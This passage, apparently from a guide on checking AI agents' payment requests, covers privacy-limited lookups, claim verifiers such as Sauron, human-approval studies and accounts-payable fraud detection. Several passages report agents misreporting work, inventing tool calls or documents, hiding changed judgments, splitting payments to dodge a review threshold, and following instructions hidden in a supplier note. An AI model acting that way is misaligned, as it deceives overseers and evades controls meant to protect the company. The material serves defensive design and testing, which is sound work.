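Sometimes the source record is a patient's or an employee's file, and the checker may have no right to read it. Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, an organization may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and health data have extra protection. In the US, HIPAA similarly requires hospitals and insurers to limit most uses and disclosures of health information to the minimum necessary, with exceptions such as treatment. So needing to check an agent's claim doesn't justify opening the whole file. The company should settle with its lawyers in advance what each check may reveal, and to whom.

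A yes-or-no query can often check a claim without revealing the file. Suppose a payroll agent requests five days of sick pay for an employee. The gate queries the personnel system to check whether it holds a doctor's certificate for those dates. The system returns only yes or no, without revealing the diagnosis to either the gate or the agent. The same method would have worked for the colleague's hotel room in Zhao and Lin's test, where the only question was whether the guest file listed the user as an authorized visitor.

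Many yes-or-no answers can add up to a full disclosure. Each can halve the remaining possibilities, so *k* questions can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities. With 17 questions of the form "Is the salary above this amount?", someone could work out any salary up to $131,072 to the dollar, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. The gate should therefore use a fixed set of questions, ask them only when a request is pending, and log every one. Even one answer can disclose too much if the question is sensitive, such as whether someone is a patient at an addiction clinic.

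The query has to include every condition that matters, because the checker won't see the surrounding notes. "Does this patient have a prescription for this drug?" could return yes even if the doctor stopped the drug yesterday. A better query would check for a prescription that is in force today and covers this dose. Besides yes and no, the system needs a third answer for missing or incomplete records, and that answer should send the request to someone authorized to open the file.

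## Judging whether the source supports the claim

The gate has fetched clause 6.2 from the signed contract. A person or a program now has to compare it with the agent's claim that the clause permits payment on invoice.

### Exact and interpretive claims

Some claims can be checked just by comparing values. If the agent says that order 7714 is for 120 units at $400, a program can compare those numbers with the fields in the order record. A program should do this wherever possible, because the comparison takes very little compute and wording can't affect the result. The program first has to put the values in the same form. "$48,600" and "48600.00 USD" are the same amount, while 03/04/2026 means March 4 in the United States and April 3 in most of Europe. It also has to pick the right field, since an invoice may show totals with and without tax.

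Other claims, such as "the contract permits payment on invoice" or "the customer accepted the new price", are interpretive, so a person or a language model has to judge them. An interpretive claim often contains exact claims, which the company should separate out. For example, whether the contract permits payment of invoice NT-2291 depends partly on what conditions clause 6.2 sets, which takes judgment to work out. It also depends on whether the invoice is for a deposit and whether the goods have arrived, which the gate can look up.

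### Why shared words are not enough

A cheap way to automate the judgment is to count shared words. *Actions with Receipts*, whose joint hash ties a claim to a passage without showing that the passage supports it, tests a rule of this kind. The rule accepts a claim if the passage contains it word for word, or if

(words in both the claim and the passage) ÷ (words in the claim) ≥ 0.5

The rule counts each different word once and ignores capital letters and single characters.

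Clause 6.2 reads: "This contract permits payment on invoice for deposits only. The buyer shall pay all other invoices after it receives the goods." The agent claims, "The contract permits payment on invoice for NT-2291." The rule counts the invoice number as two words, so the claim has nine words. Seven of them appear in the clause, which gives a score of 78%, so the rule accepts the claim.

The claim is wrong because NT-2291 is a bill for 120 units, not a deposit. The rule checks only whether the claim's words appear in the passage, so it misses any condition the claim omits, such as "deposits only". The clause would still allow the company to pay a corrected invoice for the 108 units that have arrived.

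In a set of 20 test cases, the word rule accepted 8 of the 11 unsupported claims. On a larger set, a stricter rule that required every word of the claim to appear in the passage cut false acceptances to 5.2%, but it rejected 42% of the supported claims. The agent could also get past the stricter rule by leaving out the invoice number, because every word of "The contract permits payment on invoice" is in the clause.

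The researchers also built a stronger guard. It keeps the word rule and requires every number, name and time expression in the claim to appear in the passage. It rejects a claim if the claim and the passage contain opposite terms from a list of 23 pairs, such as "before" and "after". The guard accepted none of the 11 unsupported claims, but the researchers had set it up using those same 20 cases. They then tested it on 384 new pairs of claims and passages, half of them supported. Two people labeled each pair without seeing the programs' results, and a third settled disagreements.

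| Method | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rule | 32.3% | 11.5% | 0.06 ms |
| Guard | 7.3% | 14.6% | 0.23 ms |
| Model trained to judge whether one text follows from another | 14.6% | 13.0% | 6.84 ms |
| Language-model judge | 12.0% | 11.5% | 730 ms |

The guard accepted 14 of the 192 unsupported claims, and the language-model judge accepted 23. A better model could reverse that small lead. On types of error that the researchers had kept out of the setup, the guard's acceptance rate rose to 9.4%, compared with 12.5% for the judge.

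The guard is better at catching a swapped fact than a missing condition. It would reject the agent's claim about NT-2291, but only because the number 2291 isn't in the clause. It would reject true claims about the invoice for the same reason, since a contract can't list the numbers of future invoices. If the agent left the number out, the guard would probably accept the claim, because its list of opposites has no entry for "only". If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, the guard would let about 4 of them through and wrongly reject about 139 good ones. It is therefore more useful as a quick filter before a judge than as a replacement for one.

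### A checker that fetches its own evidence

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* describes Sauron, a system from October 2026 that uses language models as judges but restricts what each one sees. Its developers, at Scale AI and the University of Arizona, built it to grade an agent's finished work against a list of criteria. One example is "The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total". It works as follows:

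1. A language model called the investigator searches the agent's log and the resulting files, using queries that return a limited amount of text.
2. The investigator proposes a claim with a type and a locator.
3. A separate verifier uses the locator to fetch the source, and rejects the claim if it can't.
4. The verifier compares exact claims with the source mechanically. It sends interpretive ones to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited text, and asks whether the text fully supports the claim.
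5. The verifier returns rejected claims with a reason, and the investigator can revise them.
6. The investigator proposes a verdict on the criterion, and a final check accepts it only if verified claims support it.
7. If the investigator runs out of time or budget, the criterion counts as unmet, with a note that evidence is missing.

The isolation in step 4 matters because an investigator that has spent many steps building a case could persuade the checker with its reasoning. For clause 6.2, the checker would see only the agent's sentence and the clause. It should answer that the clause doesn't support the sentence, because the clause allows payment on invoice only for deposits.

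The researchers tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria, each of which two people had judged independently. About 30% of the criteria were unmet. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged criteria that were really unmet) and recall (the share of unmet criteria that the checker flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Sauron's precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.97, for an F1 of 0.96. A checker that flagged everything would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.3, for an F1 of 0.46. A judge that read only the user's request and the agent's final answer scored 0.65. The full run cost about $298, or 12 cents per criterion.

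Most of Sauron's advantage over that judge seems to come from looking at records at all. A rival system that could inspect the final files but not the log scored 0.92. On a smaller set of 860 criteria, removing the log lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15, while switching off claim verification lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

Access to the records wasn't enough when the researchers planted faults. They made 637 pairs of cases, each with a faulty version and a clean one. In some faulty versions, the agent claimed an action it had never taken. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean cases. The answer-only judge, now given the whole log, detected 84% and wrongly flagged 13%. It did worst where the agent's claims conflicted with the final state of the files, because it still couldn't open them. A company would need to plant its own false cases to learn how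 a checker performs on invoices.

Sauron's judgments differed from the human judgments on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed, and Sauron usually applied the stricter reading. Companies can avoid some of these disagreements by wording the question carefully. "Does clause 6.2 permit payment of an invoice for goods before they arrive?" is less ambiguous than "Does the contract support this payment?"

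An isolated checker also depends on someone choosing the right passage. If the agent cited only the first six words of clause 6.2, "This contract permits payment on invoice", the checker would correctly find that they support the claim. The gate should therefore supply the whole clause, along with any definitions it uses and any other clause that refers to it. Long documents need care because Sauron's checker receives only the beginning and end of a source longer than 12,000 characters. The researchers also warn that text written to sway the checker can still mislead it, and their tasks all came from one agent.

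Summaries cause similar trouble. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026), seven models judged records of agents' work, then judged the same work with some of the detail hidden. When a single high-level step replaced several detailed ones, the models lost 31.0% of their originally correct verdicts. The loss was 30.9% when the hidden detail was inside another agent's work, and 20.3% when a short marker replaced the early history. Restoring the original records recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

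Some of the lost verdicts became wrong answers, and for others the model gave no usable answer. Models that judged directly gave wrong answers more often, while those told to identify their evidence first tended to abstain. Abstaining is much better than a wrong answer for a gate, because the gate can then hold the payment and ask a person.

### Professional-looking evidence with invented data

A judge that reads accurately can still reach a bad decision if the evidence is false. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested how twelve models respond to professional-looking data on questions nobody could answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could make a forecast, search the web or decline, and the right response was to decline. They made a forecast in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they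 also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators.

In a second experiment, Aggarwal replaced every figure on the panel with one from a different date and made the false figures consistent with each other. The models made a forecast in 36.8% of cases with the false panel, 37.6% with the real one, and 24.5% with a shorter panel of real figures. Aggarwal calls the shorter panel "no panel" in places, but it did show a price and a few indicators.

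The effect varies widely between models, so the averages indicate a risk with some models rather than a general rate. Three Claude models account for almost all of the effect. Their forecast rate rose from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with either full panel. Four models never made a forecast, three nearly always did, and the other two showed only a weak effect.

None of these models was checking evidence, so applying the results to a model used as a checker is an inference. Reassuringly, the models were right 99.9% of the time when they could answer a question from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. Comparing a claim with a clause is closer to that task than to forecasting.

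The greater risk, as Zhao and Lin's tests suggested for agents, is that a model goes ahead when the deciding fact is missing but the other records look complete. Asking the models to first classify whether the question could be answered cut forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, while telling them to be thorough and diligent cut them only to 47.6%. A checker's instructions should therefore begin by asking whether the passage contains enough to settle the claim, and should allow the answer "cannot tell," which holds the payment.

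The models were also good at spotting obvious mismatches, making a forecast in only 3.5% of cases when the panel belonged to a different company or asset. This is a reason to leave supplier names and order numbers in the text the checker reads.

A checker may also abandon a correct judgment after seeing someone else's. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot study, agents committed to their own reading of an image and then received a false finding. Some gave up a correct reading, and their written reasoning did not disclose the change. To guard against this, the gate can have the checker write down what clause 6.2 permits before it sees the agent's claim.

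### What human reviewers catch

People also approve many requests that they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The request looked harmless because the auditor was an approved recipient and the file had an ordinary name.

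Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

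The consequence statement for the auditor request stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rule. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of the linked statement is less certain. After adjustment, the estimated cut in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranged from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

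An accounts department might do better or worse than the volunteers, who were unpaid and had no money at stake. But half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them a reason to stay alert. A clerk who sees one bad request in 200 has much less reason to expect a problem with the next.

These figures don't show whether people looked at the evidence before they approved. *Show me the evidence* (2026), by Warren and colleagues, comes closer to measuring that. Participants saw a claim, an AI system's verdict and an explanation, and could click to open two passages of evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarizes the study, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and three people never opened any. About a third therefore skipped some of the evidence, even though their only task was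 to check the verdicts. People who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less.

An agent's explanation can make a reviewer's judgment worse. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model had written the supporting evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports, from a review of research, that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to verify. A reviewer of the Northgate payment should therefore see the text of clause 6.2 beside the claim without having to click, rather than the agent's account of why the clause applies.

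Refusing should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that requires a form to refuse but only one click to approve probably has a similar effect.

Long logs create their own difficulties. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants worked with the agent to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent's log when it listed three items in the cart, although the cart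 in the browser, which was the source record, showed only two.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The groups were too small to give precise figures, but a company that introduces a new approval screen should measure how many bad requests reviewers approve, because their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

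*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that nearly all the human oversight research it draws on predates agents that work for long periods. The results of that research may not apply to an agent whose log runs to hundreds of steps.

When a program can settle the question, it should block unsafe actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor behind their display, which tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of violations, and when it blocked one agent's actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The test cases differed from the volunteers', so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the monitor's results are a good reason to save people's attention for interpretive claims.

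For those claims, the company can make it hard to approve without reading. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. The gate could show the reviewer clause 6.2 with the question "Which invoices may we pay before the goods arrive?" It would show the agent's request to pay for 120 tools only after the reviewer had typed "deposits".

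## Fraud detection methods from accounts payable

Two invoices for the same delivery can each pass every check on its own evidence packet, so a company has to compare payments with one another to catch the duplicate. Accounts departments have long searched their records for patterns that fraud and error tend to leave, and a company can run the same searches on an agent's requests.

A pattern is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove fraud. When a request fits one, the gate should hold it and look up the source records, and the decision to pay should be based on those records.

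### Duplicates and near duplicates

An exact duplicate has the same supplier, invoice number and amount as an earlier invoice. A program can find these easily if it first removes differences in formatting, so that "NT-2291" and "nt 2291" count as the same number. It will still miss a duplicate if someone mistyped the number the first time. A rule for near duplicates might therefore flag two invoices if:

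- they come from the same supplier, or from suppliers that share a bank account
- their amounts differ by less than 1%
- their numbers differ by one changed, missing or extra character, or by two neighboring characters in reverse order
- their dates are within 90 days of each other

Invoice NT-2291 meets all four conditions. The manufacturer paid Northgate's invoice NT-2219 only 18 days earlier, for the same $48,600, and the two numbers differ only in the order of their last two digits. The earlier payment could have been for this same invoice, entered under a mistyped number.

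The clerk opens the source records for both invoices. NT-2219 belongs to a different purchase order, and the warehouse recorded a separate delivery for it, so the company owes both payments and the alarm was false. The clerk has to confirm this in the company's own systems, because a supplier that billed twice for one order could print a different order number on the second invoice.

The false alarm may still help uncover an earlier overcharge. If the earlier order was also for 120 units at $400, Northgate overcharged by $600 on that invoice too, and the overcharge wasn't flagged because it was within the 2% tolerance.

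A looser rule would catch more duplicates but also flag more legitimate invoices. For example, a landlord who charges the same rent every month and numbers the invoices 1041, 1042 and 1043 would trigger it every time. For regular bills like these, the company can instead check that it pays only one per month.

### Other patterns in payments and supplier records

| Pattern | Rule | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
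|---|---|---|---|
| Split invoices | Each invoice is below an approval limit, but their total within a set period is above it | The limit is $10,000, and a supplier bills $9,800, $9,600 and $9,900 in one week | Three separate jobs |
| Details shared with an employee | A supplier's bank account, address or phone number is also in the payroll records | A cleaning company and a purchasing clerk use the same bank account | A family business that the clerk has declared |
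| Unbroken sequence | A supplier's invoice numbers have few or no gaps over several months | Invoices 101, 102 and 103 arrive in January, February and March | A new supplier with one customer |
| Round amounts | An unusually large share of a supplier's invoices are for whole thousands | Nine of ten repair bills end in 000 | Fixed fees |
| Sudden change | A supplier's amounts, frequency or bank details depart from its history | A supplier that bills monthly sends four invoices in a week | A seasonal order |

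To find split invoices, the company should add up payments by approver as well as by supplier, because someone can spread a purchase over several suppliers. An expert in the Journal of Accountancy also recommends searching for suppliers that share a bank account or list a post office box as their address. Sister companies may legitimately share an account, so a match should only prompt a question.

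Comparing suppliers with employees requires payroll data, which most accounts staff should not see. This is therefore another case for a yes-or-no query to the personnel system. If an employee is paid into the same bank account as the supplier, someone with access to payroll records can investigate.

An unbroken sequence of invoice numbers is suspicious because it suggests that the supplier has no other customers, which is common for shell companies. Northgate seems to have other customers, because NT-2219 and NT-2291 are 72 numbers apart. If it issued them about 18 days apart, it sends roughly four invoices a day. This is weak evidence that Northgate is legitimate, since a fraudster can skip numbers. Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues, in *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*, warn that AI can produce false invoices that continue a real supplier's numbering and list its usual items.

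For sudden changes in amount, a common measure is

*z* = (new amount − average of past amounts) ÷ standard deviation of past amounts

The standard deviation measures how widely the amounts usually vary. If Northgate's past invoices averaged $42,000 with a standard deviation of $4,000, NT-2291 would have a *z* of 1.65. A company that flags values above 3 would let it pass. The new bank account is a much stronger signal, because the supplier's details had been stable until just before a large payment.

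### Benford's law

In many large collections of amounts, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the expected share that begin with the digit *d*:

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth shows why this happens. An amount that grows by a fixed percentage each year has to double to get from $1,000 to $2,000, but needs to grow only 11% to get from $9,000 to $10,000. It therefore spends much longer with 1 as its first digit than with 9.

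Suppose a company requires a second approval for payments of $5,000 or more. In a set of 10,000 payments, Benford's law predicts that about 969 amounts will begin with 4. If the company finds 1,200, the excess of 231 is almost eight times the standard deviation (about 30), so chance is unlikely to explain it. Some employees may be keeping payments just under the limit. The company would next list all payments between $4,000 and $4,999 by employee and supplier.

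The law applies only under certain conditions:

- There are at least several hundred amounts, and preferably thousands.
- They cover a wide range, for example from $10 to $100,000.
- They come from many different prices and quantities.
- No minimum or maximum cuts off the range.
- Nobody assigned the numbers, as a supplier assigns invoice numbers.

Expense claims with a $50 limit fail these conditions, so an odd distribution of first digits among them is weak evidence of fraud. A good match doesn't rule out fraud either, because a few dozen false invoices would barely change the share of each first digit in a set of 10,000. Benford's law also can't be used to check a single payment, such as the $48,600 on invoice NT-2291, because one first digit doesn't show whether an invoice is honest.

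### Anomaly scores

A company can combine several signals into one anomaly score. The simplest way is to give each signal points, such as 40 for a new bank account and 30 for a near duplicate, and to hold any payment that reaches 50. NT-2291 would score 70, so the company would hold it.

Other methods learn what is normal from past payments. Thornton and colleagues describe an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary accounting entries and rebuild them. Entries it rebuilds badly get a high anomaly score. They also describe a system that groups similar invoices so staff can review the groups that look unusual. Both methods can learn to treat an old, undiscovered fraud as normal. Their output should show which features raised the score, because a clerk who sees only "82 out of 100" doesn't know what to look up.

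PYMNTS's *AI Fights Back* (October 2026) reports that 57% of companies use no AI tools to detect fraud in supplier payments.

A company might ask an AI model to build a checker, but the results vary greatly. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had seven models build agents for business tasks. One task was to check supplier invoices against contracts and company policy and flag anomalies. Each model built its agent three times, and its score counted only the worst of the three results on each of 60 test cases.

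Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on the invoice task in one set-up, but only 26% when the researchers also had it write its own tests and use them to improve the agent. GPT-5.5 ranged from 0% to 81.4%, depending on the set-up. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8's own tests showed its invoice agent improving by 54.9 points, but the agent's score on the researchers' cases didn't change. A company should therefore test any such checker on invoices that the checker's builder has never seen.

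### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when bad requests are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests are bad, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good ones. It would flag 45 bad requests and about 498 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good requests | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
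| All requests | about 543 | about 9,457 | 10,000 |

The share of alarms that are right is

45 ÷ 543 = 8.3%

About eleven of every twelve alarms are false, but the detector is still useful because a flagged request is nearly 17 times as likely to be bad as the average request. If each alarm costs $25 to investigate, the company spends about $13,600, or $300 for each bad request it finds. That expense is worthwhile for invoices like NT-2291, but not for $50 expense claims.

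The company can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more bad requests. If a stricter setting flagged 1% of good requests and caught 60% of bad ones, it would raise about 130 alarms, 30 of them (23%) correct. But it would miss 20 bad requests instead of 5.

Clerks who see eleven false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all. To prevent this, the company can record how often each rule's alarms are real, then tighten or drop the rules whose alarms rarely are. It can also have a program look up the related records before a clerk sees the alarm. For the near-duplicate alarm on NT-2291, a program could have found the two orders and two goods receipts.

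### How common AI-made receipts are

Most published figures on AI-made receipts come from companies that sell software to detect them or to manage expenses. AppZen, one of these companies, found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it detected in March 2025. By mid-May 2026, AI-made receipts made up 70.8% of the fakes it detected, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*.

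This is a share of the fakes AppZen caught, so it could have risen partly because the company's software got better at recognizing AI images. AppZen also says fakes of all kinds are still an extremely small percentage of receipts. They are concentrated among a few employees, who often keep the amounts low enough for automatic approval. One employee submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50 and totaling about $2,200.

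Surveys give much higher figures because they count people instead of receipts. Emburse, which sells expense software, published two in June. According to the titles and summaries of its press releases, *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026) and *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* (2026), about 40% of employees in the United States and 29% in Britain have used AI to fake or alter receipts. Thornton and colleagues cite a 2025 article in which only 24% of employees admitted to expense fraud of any kind. Such a large rise in a year would be surprising, so the surveys probably used different questions or sampled different groups of people.

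*AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 750 finance professionals in the United States by the payables software company Yooz. In the survey, 70% said their organization had experienced an attempted payment fraud in the past two years or could not rule one out. The share that knew of an attempt must be lower, and the question wasn't limited to fraud that used AI.

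Experts disagree about how convincing the fakes are. Schneier's *Faking Receipts with AI* quotes a Financial Times report on fakes with creased paper, signatures and items that matched real menus. Expense software companies supplied the examples. One expert told ICAEW that no AI-made receipt had yet fooled them, and that companies should have had proper reviews anyway. The point about reviews is fair, but the expert may have missed some fakes, because people who have been fooled by one usually don't know it.

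### How well forensic tools detect forged documents

Document forensics looks for signs of forgery in the document itself. Image tools examine textures, edges and noise, while file tools read hidden data such as the name of the software that last saved a PDF. In tests, the image tools often fail when AI has changed only a small part of a real document.

*AIForge-Doc* is a set of 4,061 financial documents in which AI replaced selected fields, along with the 4,061 originals. Its developers tested three detectors and measured the chance that each would give a random forgery a higher score than a random genuine document. Guessing gives 0.5. Eftsure's *Is there still a way to tell a real document* lists the results of *AIForge-Doc* (2026):

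| Detector | Score on older kinds of forgery | Score on AI-edited documents |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor, for images in general | 0.96 | 0.751 |
| DocTamper, for documents | 0.98 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o, a general AI model | Not given | 0.509 |

Thornton and colleagues had similar results with 5,324 invoices and receipts that they altered with AI. Their best detector was right 52.9% of the time on receipts and 50.1% on invoices. This is about as accurate as random guessing, though they call it promising. Sage, an accounting software company, helped fund the work.

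People are no better at detecting this kind of forgery. In a study of more than 3,000 documents altered with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, participants identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

Receipts that AI makes from scratch have been easier to detect. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, showed 935 such receipts and 300 real ones to five AI models and 30 people. The people rated how realistic each receipt looked, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less out of 5 as "fake".

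| Reviewer | AI-made receipts caught | Real receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |

Bad arithmetic was the main clue that a receipt was AI-made. The image generator drew plausible numbers without calculating them, so the prices often didn't add up to the subtotal. Claude Sonnet 4 reported that the sum was wrong on 97.2% of the AI-made receipts. People looked only at appearance, for a median of 14 seconds per receipt, so they had little chance of noticing the errors.

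A forger can avoid arithmetic errors by adding up the prices first. When Zhang and colleagues discounted the cases that a model had caught by arithmetic alone, Claude Sonnet 4's F1, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918. The model could still use other clues, such as addresses that didn't exist. But the result may not hold for newer image generators, because all the fakes came from a single generator that is now old. Several of the researchers also work with Scam.AI, which sells fraud detection.

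False alarms would also be a problem in practice. If 50 of 10,000 receipts were fake, Claude Sonnet 4 would catch about 49 but flag nearly 700 real ones, so only about one in fifteen flagged receipts would be fake.

PDFs are harder still, because an AI agent can change the text inside the original file and keep its fonts and layout. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), also from Scam.AI, used this method to make 134 forged bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms from 47 real ones. They changed names, addresses and account numbers but did not change the amounts. Three experienced loan reviewers then examined the files without knowing that anyone had altered them.

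Reviewers cited real evidence of the forgery in only 14 of their 132 judgments (10.6%). In all 14, the evidence was mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. When reviewers complained about a file's appearance, the original had the same feature. The study was small and included no genuine files, so it can't show how often reviewers would wrongly suspect an honest applicant.

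The reviewers missed most of the mismatches. Ren and colleagues found disagreeing identifiers in 101 of the 132 files, within one file or between files from the same applicant. Comparing account numbers across documents is easy for a program, so a gate should do it for every packet. It should also check the arithmetic on every invoice. NT-2291 passes this check despite its wrong price, because 120 × $405 is $48,600.

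A supplier could instead add an invisible watermark to its invoices before sending them, so a program could later find any altered area. *VeriOrigin* (2026) tested this on 100 documents and located the changed fields with an F1 of 0.955. Saving the page as a high-quality JPEG, as office software often does, cut the F1 to 0.319. A digital signature is simpler for an invoice that stays in electronic form, although it can't show which part of the page someone changed.

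### How companies find fraud in practice

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about frauds that employees, managers and owners committed against their own organizations. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first revealed 43% of them, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions or data first revealed only 3%, compared with 4% discovered by accident.

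When the fraud occurred, 49% of the organizations had some form of proactive data monitoring, so a lack of monitoring doesn't fully explain the low figure. Even if every fraud first revealed by automated monitoring occurred at those organizations, those frauds would make up only about 6% of their cases. But the survey includes only frauds that happened and that someone later found, so it leaves out payments that an automated check stopped in time. It also leaves out most fraud by outsiders, such as the thief in Northgate's mailbox.

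Organizations with data monitoring had a median fraud loss of $70,000, compared with $150,000 for those without it, and the frauds against them lasted nine months instead of 16. Monitoring may have helped, but organizations that have it probably have other good controls too. Monitoring was also more common in organizations with at least 100 employees (58%) than in smaller ones (17%).

The survey suggests that using agents could reduce the number of tips about fraud. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and they can report only what they see. If agents process invoices that clerks used to read, fewer people will have a chance to notice that something is wrong. Customers supplied 21% of tips and suppliers 11%, so a company that automates its payments should make it easy for both to reach a person.

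### What carries over to agents

Several of these rules assume that someone wants money and is afraid of getting caught. An agent that misreads a quantity or copies the wrong account number has no reason to keep the payment below a limit or choose a round amount. Its mistakes will often look like ordinary payments, so split-invoice rules and Benford's law tests will usually miss them. Duplicate detection works better because it doesn't depend on a motive. For example, an agent may resend a request after the payment system times out, even though the first one went through.

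Agents also repeat mistakes on a much larger scale than clerks, who affect only the invoices they handle. An agent that misunderstands a supplier's invoice format may make the same mistake on every invoice in that format. In the Acme case, the agent with the outdated procedure could have skipped the extra review for every invoice between $25,000 and $50,000.

If all 50 bad requests in the base-rate calculation have the same cause, a detector that catches 90% of bad requests on average may catch all of them or none. A detector that learns from recent payments may also start to classify the mistake as normal. The company should therefore compare an agent's requests with payments from before the last change to the agent's model, instructions or tools. After one confirmed mistake, the company should search for every other request that the same version handled in the same way.

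An agent that can see a threshold may also work around it. For example, an agent tasked with getting invoices paid quickly might learn that the gate holds requests above $10,000 and split a $12,000 payment into two of $6,000, without intending fraud. The company can hide the limit from the agent, as it would a price tolerance, and have the gate return only "held for review". The agent could still work out the limit from which requests pass, so it is safer to apply the limit to the total of all requests for the same order.

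Some signals are specific to agents, and researchers have tested a few of them:

| Signal | Possible cause | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| The packet cites a tool call that isn't in the log | The agent invented the lookup | Basu's program caught most planted cases |
| The agent's claims conflict with the log or the final files | The agent misreported its work | Sauron detected nearly all planted faults of several kinds |
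| An outsider could have written the account number or amount | A forged document or prompt injection | On existing test sets, Sequeira and colleagues' system blocked most attacks but also about a third of legitimate runs |
| The same detailed wording appears in many packets | The agent copied or invented a reason | Untested suggestion |
| The evidence is dated after the decision | Someone created support for a decision already made | Untested suggestion |
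| The log shows the agent writing a file that it presents as a supplier's document | The agent made the document itself | Untested suggestion |

None of these tests used a company's real payments, and a company should try the untested signals on its own packets before relying on them. A rule for flagging identical wording will need care, because an agent may honestly write "The invoice matches the order" thousands of times. Forty packets that quote the same manager as saying "Fine by me, go ahead" are more suspicious, as are several unrelated invoices that cite the same approval number.

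The gate can detect evidence dated after the decision by comparing the time of the agent's first payment request with the times in the log and the source records. If the agent asked to pay at 10:02 and first searched for an approval at 10:05, it made the request without that evidence. An approval entry created at 10:04 could have an innocent explanation, such as a manager who agreed by phone and entered the approval later, so the clerk should ask the manager directly.

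## Combining the checks and testing whether they work

None of the three families of method answers all five questions about a piece of evidence, so a company needs all three.

| | Machine-checkable provenance | Lookups in independent systems | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the record exist? | Shows only whether the agent fetched it | Yes, if the register is complete | No |
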